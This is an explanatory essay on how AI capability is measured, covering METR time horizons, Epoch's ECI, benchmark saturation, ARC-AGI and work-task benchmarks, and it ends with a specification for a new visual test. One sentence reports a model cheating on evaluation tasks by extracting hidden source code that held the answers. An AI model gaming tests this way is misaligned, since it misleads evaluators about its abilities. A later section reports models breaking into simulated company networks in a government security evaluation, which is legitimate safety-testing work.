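The time a task takes people is an imperfect measure of how hard it is for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used results from 26 models on 228 tasks to estimate each task's difficulty for AI separately from its human completion time. Among tasks that take people between about two and 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly any harder for models. Increasing a model's time horizon from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

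The human times are also uncertain. METR thinks they probably overstate what an expert would need, because the people it hires don't know the project as well as a regular employee would. But it averages only successful attempts, which could make the times too short. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), ErnestScribbler, a user of the forum LessWrong, found that accounting for failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. If the human times were systematically wrong by as much as people usually differ from one another, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3.

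The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of this analysis. If all the human times are too long by the same factor, so is every model's horizon, and the growth rate stays the same. The pace of improvement is therefore better established than the horizon of any one model. However, ErnestScribbler could not rule out an error that varies with task length, which might arise if METR gave harder tasks to more skilled people.

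### When a model outruns the longest tasks

A time horizon becomes much less certain when a model succeeds at most of the longest tasks. If the longest tasks take people 16 hours and a model completes 90% of them, its time horizon, the task length at which its success rate would fall to 50%, lies beyond the data and depends on the slope of the curve. A slope of 1 gives a horizon of 73 hours, and a slope of 0.5 gives 336 hours. The slope is hard to estimate because the model has failed so few tasks.

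In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks but acknowledged that few were beyond the newest models. Cotra gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours around the 12-hour estimate of Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon. The upper end is more than 12 times the lower, a gap of about 13 months of progress at the latest doubling rate. In May, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

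Details of the analysis matter more in this situation. METR (2026) corrected a mistake in how it fitted the curves, which shortened the horizons of recent models by up to 20% but had less effect on older ones. METR's (2026) result for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how METR treated cheating, such as extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested with the same basic harness.

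METR's November update added tasks that would take people far longer, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Adding hard tasks is the right remedy, but it is expensive. Timing three professionals on a 40-hour task takes 120 hours of paid work, and some of them may fail, so test makers will probably rely more on estimated times for the longest tasks. This makes measurements from those tasks less precise.

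### Why a perfect score has no upper limit

The same problem affects any scale based on item response theory. If a model correctly answers 100 questions of difficulty 0, with a slope of 1, its ability is probably at least 3.5, since a less able model would have had less than a 5% chance of a perfect score. But an ability of 5, 10 or 50 would explain the result at least as well. Answering another 100 such questions correctly would raise the lower limit only to 4.2 and still set no upper limit.

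The ECI's formula never predicts a score of exactly 100%, so Epoch AI replaces perfect scores with 99.9% before it fits the index. On a benchmark with ARC-AGI's slope, 99.9% corresponds to an ability about 33 points above the benchmark's difficulty, while 99% would correspond to only 22 points. A model's other scores reduce the effect of this choice on its final ECI, but the choice can still matter, as Tim H (2026) pointed out in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*.

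Epoch AI also includes a model only if at least four of its scores fall between 10% and 90%, after adjustments that make the benchmarks comparable. A future model that scored above 90% on all but three benchmarks would therefore get no ECI. The index can keep tracking progress after any single benchmark saturates, but only if people keep adding harder ones.

Ratings from human votes, such as those on the Arena, use a similar curve but replace a question's difficulty with a rival model's rating, so they have no fixed ceiling. However, they measure which answers people prefer, and voters may not be able to tell which of two expert-level answers is correct. Epoch AI leaves these ratings out of the ECI because the index's formula requires scores between 0 and 1.

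### Strong in mathematics, weak in vision

The ECI assumes that a single ability can explain a model's scores on every benchmark. This is a reasonable simplification when models that do better on one test usually do better on the others, but it fails when models have different strengths.

Suppose model A has an ability of 4 in mathematics and 0 in vision, while model B has 2 in both. On tests of difficulty 2 with a slope of 1, A scores 88% in mathematics and 12% in vision, and B scores 50% on each. Their average scores are equal, but only B would be much use for a job that involves looking at pictures. The ranking would also depend on the choice of tests, since an index with nine mathematics benchmarks for every vision benchmark would put A well ahead.

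The limits of a single ability score are even clearer when models are compared with people. GPT-6 Astra solved nearly all of FrontierMath's hardest tier, where most people could not solve a single problem, but trailed people by almost 40 points on Humanity's Sixth Sense, which tests understanding of pictures. A statistical model with one dimension of ability can't account for both results, because whoever has more ability should do better on both tests.

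Differences between the leading models are smaller but still large enough to matter. Epoch AI calculates separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee gives these results:

| Model | Overall | Mathematics | Software engineering |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 166 | 170 | 164 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 164 | – | 167 |

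A software company that chose by overall score alone would have picked the model that scored lower on software. None of these three specialised indices would reveal a weakness in vision.

The ECI and METR's time horizon imply similar rates of progress, but they can differ on individual models. When Epoch AI launched the index, it found that five extra points corresponded to roughly a doubling of the time horizon. At 14 points a year, that implies a doubling about every 4.3 months, which is close to the recent rate. Yet GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 both have an ECI of 150, while METR's estimated time horizon for Claude is about twice as long as for GPT-5. Some of that difference may be measurement error, and some may reflect Claude's strength in the kind of software tasks METR uses.

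*General capability* (Lewis, 2026) raises a more basic objection, arguing that no measure of AI capability has units of equal size, as degrees Celsius do for temperature. Epoch AI says that a rise from 100 to 110 on its scale should in theory be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. But that depends on the choice of a logistic curve. If part of the scale were stretched and the curve adjusted to match, the model would predict exactly the same scores. If Lewis is right, these scales can still show which model is more capable, but a steeper line on a chart is weak evidence that progress in general has accelerated.

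Both scales also depend mostly on tasks with clear instructions and answers that a program can check. Newsroom America reports that METR's November update included tasks that require more judgment, such as designing a new AI evaluation. METR's staff found none of the models' designs useful, but Claude Opus 5.5 was "borderline above the bar" on such tasks, while models a year earlier had been clearly below it.

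The gap may be large in everyday work as well. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared time horizons that other people extrapolated from the ECI with OpenAI's and Google's figures for their internal work. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. The extrapolation may explain part of this difference, since METR did not measure those horizons directly. But OpenAI has reported that its models do worse on tasks from its employees than on METR's original tasks, so a horizon of one work week does not mean a model can take over a week of an employee's work.

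## What makes an evaluation stay useful as models improve?

Scales such as the ECI need a steady supply of tests that the leading models have not yet mastered, so it matters which kinds of test last. Akhtar and colleagues sorted their 60 benchmarks by features such as size and question format, then looked at how each feature relates to saturation:

| Feature | Benchmarks compared | Relation to saturation |
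|---|---|---|
| Size | all 60 | larger tests are less saturated |
| Who wrote the questions | experts, crowd workers or machines | expert-written tests are less saturated at similar ages |
| Access to the questions | 4 private, 56 public | no clear difference |
| Answer format | 28 closed (such as multiple choice), 31 open-ended | no clear difference |
| Wording | 14 with fixed templates, 46 with varied wording | no clear difference |
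| Language | 44 in English only, 16 multilingual | multilingual tests are less saturated, but also 16 months younger on average |

They also fitted a statistical model to all the features at once. Age and size had the most consistent effects: older tests were more saturated, and larger tests were less so. But the age trend is not statistically significant on its own, and a single snapshot of 60 leaderboards cannot show that age causes saturation.

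The finding about private questions is weak because the study had only four private benchmarks. Suppose 50% of public benchmarks are saturated and keeping questions private lowers that to 25%. Two or more of the four private benchmarks would still be saturated about 26% of the time, which would look like no benefit. Even if none of the four were saturated, the result would not have been convincing, because it would happen 6% of the time if privacy made no difference.

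The finding about size follows partly from the saturation index, which compares the leading models' scores with an uncertainty that shrinks as a test grows. If the best model scores 92% and the fifth-best 89%, the index is 0.95 for a test of 100 questions and 0.59 for a test of 10,000. This difference is justified because a larger test can detect smaller differences between models. But more questions help only while the models differ, and even a 10,000-question test can't distinguish models that answer every question correctly.

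Akhtar and colleagues named BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult language tasks, and ARC-AGI as examples of expert-written tests that had lasted. Models have since solved the ARC grid puzzles, including the private ones, on which Faisal reports that four contest teams scored above 85%. Expert authors may have delayed saturation mainly by writing harder questions, which helps only until models can answer them.

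Private questions did not stop people from solving the ARC benchmark, but they also matter because they made the high scores credible. The 2025 ARC contest attracted 1,455 teams and 15,154 entries, according to Chollet and colleagues. If the final tasks had been public, some teams would probably have trained on them, and a high score would have meant little.

Outsiders have to trust whoever holds the private questions. In *Announcing ARC Prize Verified*, ARC Prize introduced a panel of four outside academics to audit its testing. It also announced donations from five AI companies and said they do not affect scores. An audit is a sensible precaution, since the foundation may test its donors' models.

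### Replacing the questions

Some benchmark makers regularly replace their questions so that models cannot have memorized the answers. Two such benchmarks were still highly saturated in the study. LiveBench had a saturation index of 0.99, and LiveCodeBench, a programming test, had 0.77, with its top five models only 3.9 points apart. New questions from the same source are about as hard as the old ones, so a model that has learned to answer that type of question will do well on every edition.

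Akhtar and colleagues still recommend regular updates, citing Dynabench, where people keep writing questions that current models get wrong. Dynabench was not among their 60 benchmarks, so the index provides no evidence for this example. The method also exaggerates the gap between models and people, because the question writers select questions that models fail.

Changes to a test also make it harder to follow progress. In September, Mercor (2026) released version 1.1 of APEX-Agents, its benchmark of office work, because the old grading had rewarded noncommittal answers. Claude Fable 5.1 stayed first with 68.6%, but the order of the other models changed. Benchmark makers can reduce this problem by running the same models on both versions, or by keeping some old questions in each new version.

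### Adjustable difficulty

In subjects such as planning, a program can generate any number of tasks and make them harder as models improve. Blocksworld test designers, for example, could add blocks until the leading models solved about half of the tasks, which is when each task provides the most information. Akhtar and colleagues found low saturation among fully synthetic benchmarks, but those benchmarks were recent, so it is too early to say whether they last longer.

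Making tasks larger can be the wrong way to make them harder. Corrêa and colleagues used Blocksworld tasks with up to 477 blocks, which no person could reasonably solve by hand, so comparing models with people is no longer practical. A model that knows a general strategy or can write a program may solve tasks of every size. A model that fails only on the largest tasks may understand them but make a mistake somewhere in a long answer.

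Games that change on every run offer more variety. In the card game Slay the Spire, the player meets different cards and opponents each time. Mantell and Stewart report in the 23 October issue of *The Epoch Brief* that within six months the best models went from struggling to beat the game to winning over 90% of runs at its base difficulty. The game has harder settings, so Epoch AI can raise the difficulty without building a new test.

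Epoch AI also has models play the board game Earthborne Rangers ten times, with eight games for practice and two for a score. This tests whether a model learns from experience, and at launch Epoch AI found that models did not improve with practice. Since GPT-6 Astra's release, frontier models have on average outperformed the median person. The headline result is the better of the two scored games, so it somewhat overstates a model's typical play.

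### Efficiency and cost

A test can still distinguish between models that solve every task if it also records what each solution cost. ARC Prize plots cost against score for this reason. Two models that both score 99% may differ tenfold in cost, and a later model can always be cheaper.

How those costs compare with a person's depends on what the makers count. GPT-6 Astra's best run on ARC-AGI-3 cost about 27 times as much per game as ARC Prize paid its human testers, but that payment was mostly for their time and willingness to take part. ARC Prize also estimated the energy a person's brain uses during one game, which would cost about 0.067 cents at electricity prices. By that measure, Astra cost about 500,000 times as much as a person.

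Prices also reflect business decisions, so a discount can look like a technical improvement. Counting actions avoids this problem, but it works only for tasks that a model completes step by step.

### Problems that nobody has solved

A benchmark can use unsolved problems, whose answers nobody can leak. In mathematics, a computer can check a proposed proof, so the benchmark's makers do not need to know the answer. This avoids faulty answer keys like those Chandra and colleagues found in their physics test. FrontierMath Erdős is one such benchmark, and Epoch AI runs another, FrontierMath: Open Problems.

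Tests made of unsolved problems are better for recording what AI has achieved than for measuring small differences in ability between models. GPT-6 Astra's 3% on FrontierMath Erdős came from two solved problems out of 68, and a lead of two problems over a model that solved none could easily be luck. Also, nobody can know in advance how hard an unsolved problem is. Once a solution is published, the problem is no longer a reliable test, because later models may have seen the solution.

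### Paid work

Other benchmarks consist of tasks that people do for money. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, compared three of them. The last row adds later results from Anthropic and Mercor:

| | Remote Labor Index | APEX-Agents | GDPval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 240 | 480 | 1,320 |
| Type of work | freelance projects such as design, video and music | banking, consulting and corporate law | digital tasks from 44 occupations |
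| Average human time | 29 hours | 2 hours | 7 hours |
| Grading | people compare the result with a freelancer's | an AI model applies a checklist | experts compare the result with a professional's |
| Best score, February 2026 | 4% | 30% | 74% |
| Later score | 41.3% (November) | 68.6% (September, version 1.1) | – |

The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI built the Remote Labor Index from projects that freelancers had completed for clients, at an average price of $600. In one project, the AI must use photographs of a set of earbuds to create a 3D model and five animations of them. The score is the share of projects on which judges consider the AI's work at least as good as the freelancer's.

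The best score was 2.5% when the index came out in October 2025. When Anthropic announced Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026, it reported that the model scored 41.3%, equivalent to 99 of the 240 projects.

Some of the increase comes from better harnesses. Brand and Burnham explain that the first models had one hour per project and little of the software they needed, and that the makers later improved both. Human Progress' *A significant increase in digital labor automation* quotes the makers as saying they also paired newer models with stronger software. But the models differ too. Anthropic's comparison gives about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. If all three ran under similar conditions, Fable 5.2's lead over the other two is nearly five standard errors.

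Human parity on this kind of test is 50% plus half the share of ties, not 100%. Two equally good freelancers would each win equally often, and a tie counts for both because the score is how often one's work is at least as good as the other's. A score of 41.3% is therefore closer to human parity than it looks. On GDPval, GPT-5.2 Pro won 60% of comparisons and tied 14%, for a score of 74%. With that many ties, parity would be 57%, so the model was already above the level of the professionals whose work it was compared with.

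This does not mean that AI can do those professionals' jobs. In all three benchmarks, the model gets one set of instructions and delivers one result, without asking questions or receiving feedback. Brand and Burnham expect models with high scores to lead people to delegate and check more work, rather than to replace whole professions. They also found that about 5% of GDPval tasks had become dated. One task is to write an outlook for the energy market in the first half of 2025, which is easier now that the period is over.

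New benchmarks of work tasks still start with low scores. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) tested models in fields such as chip design, biology and finance, and the best one scored 12%.

### When models do an organisation's own work

In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) give three reasons why benchmark scores can rise faster than AI's economic impact. Benchmark makers often design tests to compare new models with old ones rather than with people. They also favour tasks that are easy to grade, and companies sometimes train models for the tests.

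Epoch AI therefore tested models on its own work, including designing graphics and planning research projects. The models had to gather context and use tools, and graders applied the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees. In October, six models attempted 11 tasks, and Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied for the highest average score, at 65%.

Hong published results for six newer models in November, and none met the employee standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra score about the same on the ECI, but GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% on Epoch AI's tasks, 17 points lower than Fable 5.2. An employer choosing between them by ECI score would have missed that difference.

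The size of the gap is uncertain because the test is small. Suppose it again had 11 tasks, and the gap between the two models had a standard deviation of 25 points across tasks. The average gap would then have a standard error of 7.5 points, so the 17-point gap would probably, but not certainly, be more than chance. The tasks also come from one research organisation, and the models might rank differently on another employer's tasks. Because the tasks are graded by hand, adding enough of them to settle the question would take a lot of work.

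### ARC-AGI-4 and the goalposts

TBPN Digest's *ARC Prize launches ARC AGI v3* (2026) reported in March that the ARC Prize Foundation had started work on ARC-AGI-4 and planned a fifth version. The foundation intended to release one a year for two years if progress justified it. A yearly schedule may be too slow, since GPT-6 Astra came close to the maximum score on ARC-AGI-3 within six months.

After that result, ARC Prize said it was exploring how to test open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build better AI. Case and Danger also describe ARC-AGI-4 as a test of open-ended innovation. Such a test would be harder to score than a game because an invention has no answer key, so someone has to judge whether it is new and useful.

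One objection to this succession of tests is that no result can ever count as success if the makers respond to every high score with a harder test. ARC Prize replies that the series measures the "residual gap" between current AI and AGI, so the tests have to change as the gap does. It had also said when it launched ARC-AGI-3 that saturating the benchmark would not be proof of AGI. According to TBPN Digest, the series will end when ARC Prize can find no more gaps to test.

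The reply answers the charge that ARC Prize changed its criteria after the fact. The end point is still vague, because people who keep looking for differences between humans and AI will probably always find one. The end point is also one-sided, because it leaves out the many tasks on which models already do better than people.

The foundation has also changed how it describes ARC-AGI-3. At the launch, ARC Prize (2026) associated the benchmark with AI that can "genuinely explore, learn, and adapt in unfamiliar situations". In September it acknowledged that Astra "clears this bar", but it emphasized the games' narrow scope more than before. Benchmark makers could avoid much of this argument by stating before release what a high score would and would not show.

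### When a safety test can no longer rule anything out

Companies and governments also use tests to decide whether a model is safe to release. They may argue that a model cannot cause a certain kind of harm because it fails at an easier task. A test on which all models score zero may therefore be very useful for safety, even though it cannot rank them. Once every new model passes, the test can no longer show that a dangerous ability is absent.

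A few failures, however, are weak evidence that a model can't do a task. If a model fails ten independent attempts, its true success rate could still be as high as 26%, at the usual 95% confidence level. After 100 failures the upper limit is about 3%, but with a 3% success rate, someone who tried another 100 times would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

Safety tests can lose their value quickly, as they have in cybersecurity. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests whether models can break into simulated company networks. A model first beat its small, weakly defended network in April 2026. On 1 December, the institute reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* that both models had compromised its hardest network in every completed run. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had never compromised it. OpenAI had already reported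 that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, another security test.

The institute ran the models with their safeguards off and no active defenders, and a setup error gave them extra access at the start. The result therefore does not show that the models could break into any real company. It is still evidence of a dangerous ability, and the institute says it supports OpenAI's "Critical" cybersecurity rating for both models. But the institute can no longer use this network to show that a future model lacks the ability.

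The case for releasing such a model must then depend on safeguards, monitoring or access restrictions, and testers have to check whether people can get around them. Testers can also build harder networks with active defenders, ideally before models beat the existing test, because success rates can go from zero to 100% between one model and the next.

### A specification for a new visual test

A new test could measure how well models judge depth in a flat image, a weakness that tools barely reduced on Humanity's Sixth Sense. Each question would show a photograph with ten labelled objects and ask which one is closest to a hanging lamp. The makers would arrange the scenes and measure all the distances, so the correct answer would not depend on annotators agreeing.

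The test has 1,600 scored questions. For two models that score around 50%, the difference between their scores has a standard error of about 1.8 percentage points. The test therefore has an 80% chance of detecting a true lead of five points at the 95% confidence level. The makers set four levels of difficulty by changing the distances and the amount of clutter. They do not remove questions that current models can answer. The hardest level should be difficult for people too, so the test can still measure progress beyond the human average.

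The benchmark's makers publish 200 questions as examples and keep the scored questions private. Each year they replace 400 of the scored questions with new ones that people find equally hard. If a model that scores around 50% does more than about six percentage points better on the 1,200 older questions than on the new ones, the older ones have probably leaked.

For the human baseline, 300 adults from the general public each answer 80 questions in a supervised 90-minute session, so 15 people answer each question. At ARC Prize's rate of $115 per session, this would cost $34,500 before any bonuses. The sessions take place in person to prevent leaks. ARC Prize did the same for its grid puzzles, according to AI Engineer's notes on a 2025 conference talk. The makers publish the average score of all participants, including those who did badly.

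Every model also takes the test without the photographs and is told to guess. Random guessing would score 10% on average, with a standard error of 0.75 points, so a score above 12% would be a reason to look for clues in the wording. In a second control, the model receives the measured positions as text. A model that does well with the text but badly with the photographs has trouble seeing the scene, while one that does badly with both has trouble reasoning about it.

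The makers report results for three harnesses separately:

- no tools, for the comparison with people
- a standard set of image tools and Python, the same for every model
- the company's own tools and memory settings

Each result is the average of three runs and comes with the reasoning effort, image resolution and cost.

The test's makers publish a retirement rule at launch. Outside reviewers first recheck 200 questions to estimate the highest achievable score, or ceiling. If 1% of the questions are faulty, the ceiling is about 99%. The makers stop using the test to rank the leading models when, at two half-yearly reviews in a row, the best score is within two points of the ceiling and the first- and fifth-ranked models are less than 1.96 standard errors apart.

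The test would continue if the leading models scored 97% and 95%, which would be 2.9 standard errors apart, but would be due for retirement if their scores were 98.5% and 98%, only 1.1 standard errors apart. If the leaders were tied at 60%, the makers would keep the test, because the scores of better models might again differ enough to tell those models apart. The makers would start work on a harder edition when the best model reached 80%, and keep the old one for checking smaller models.
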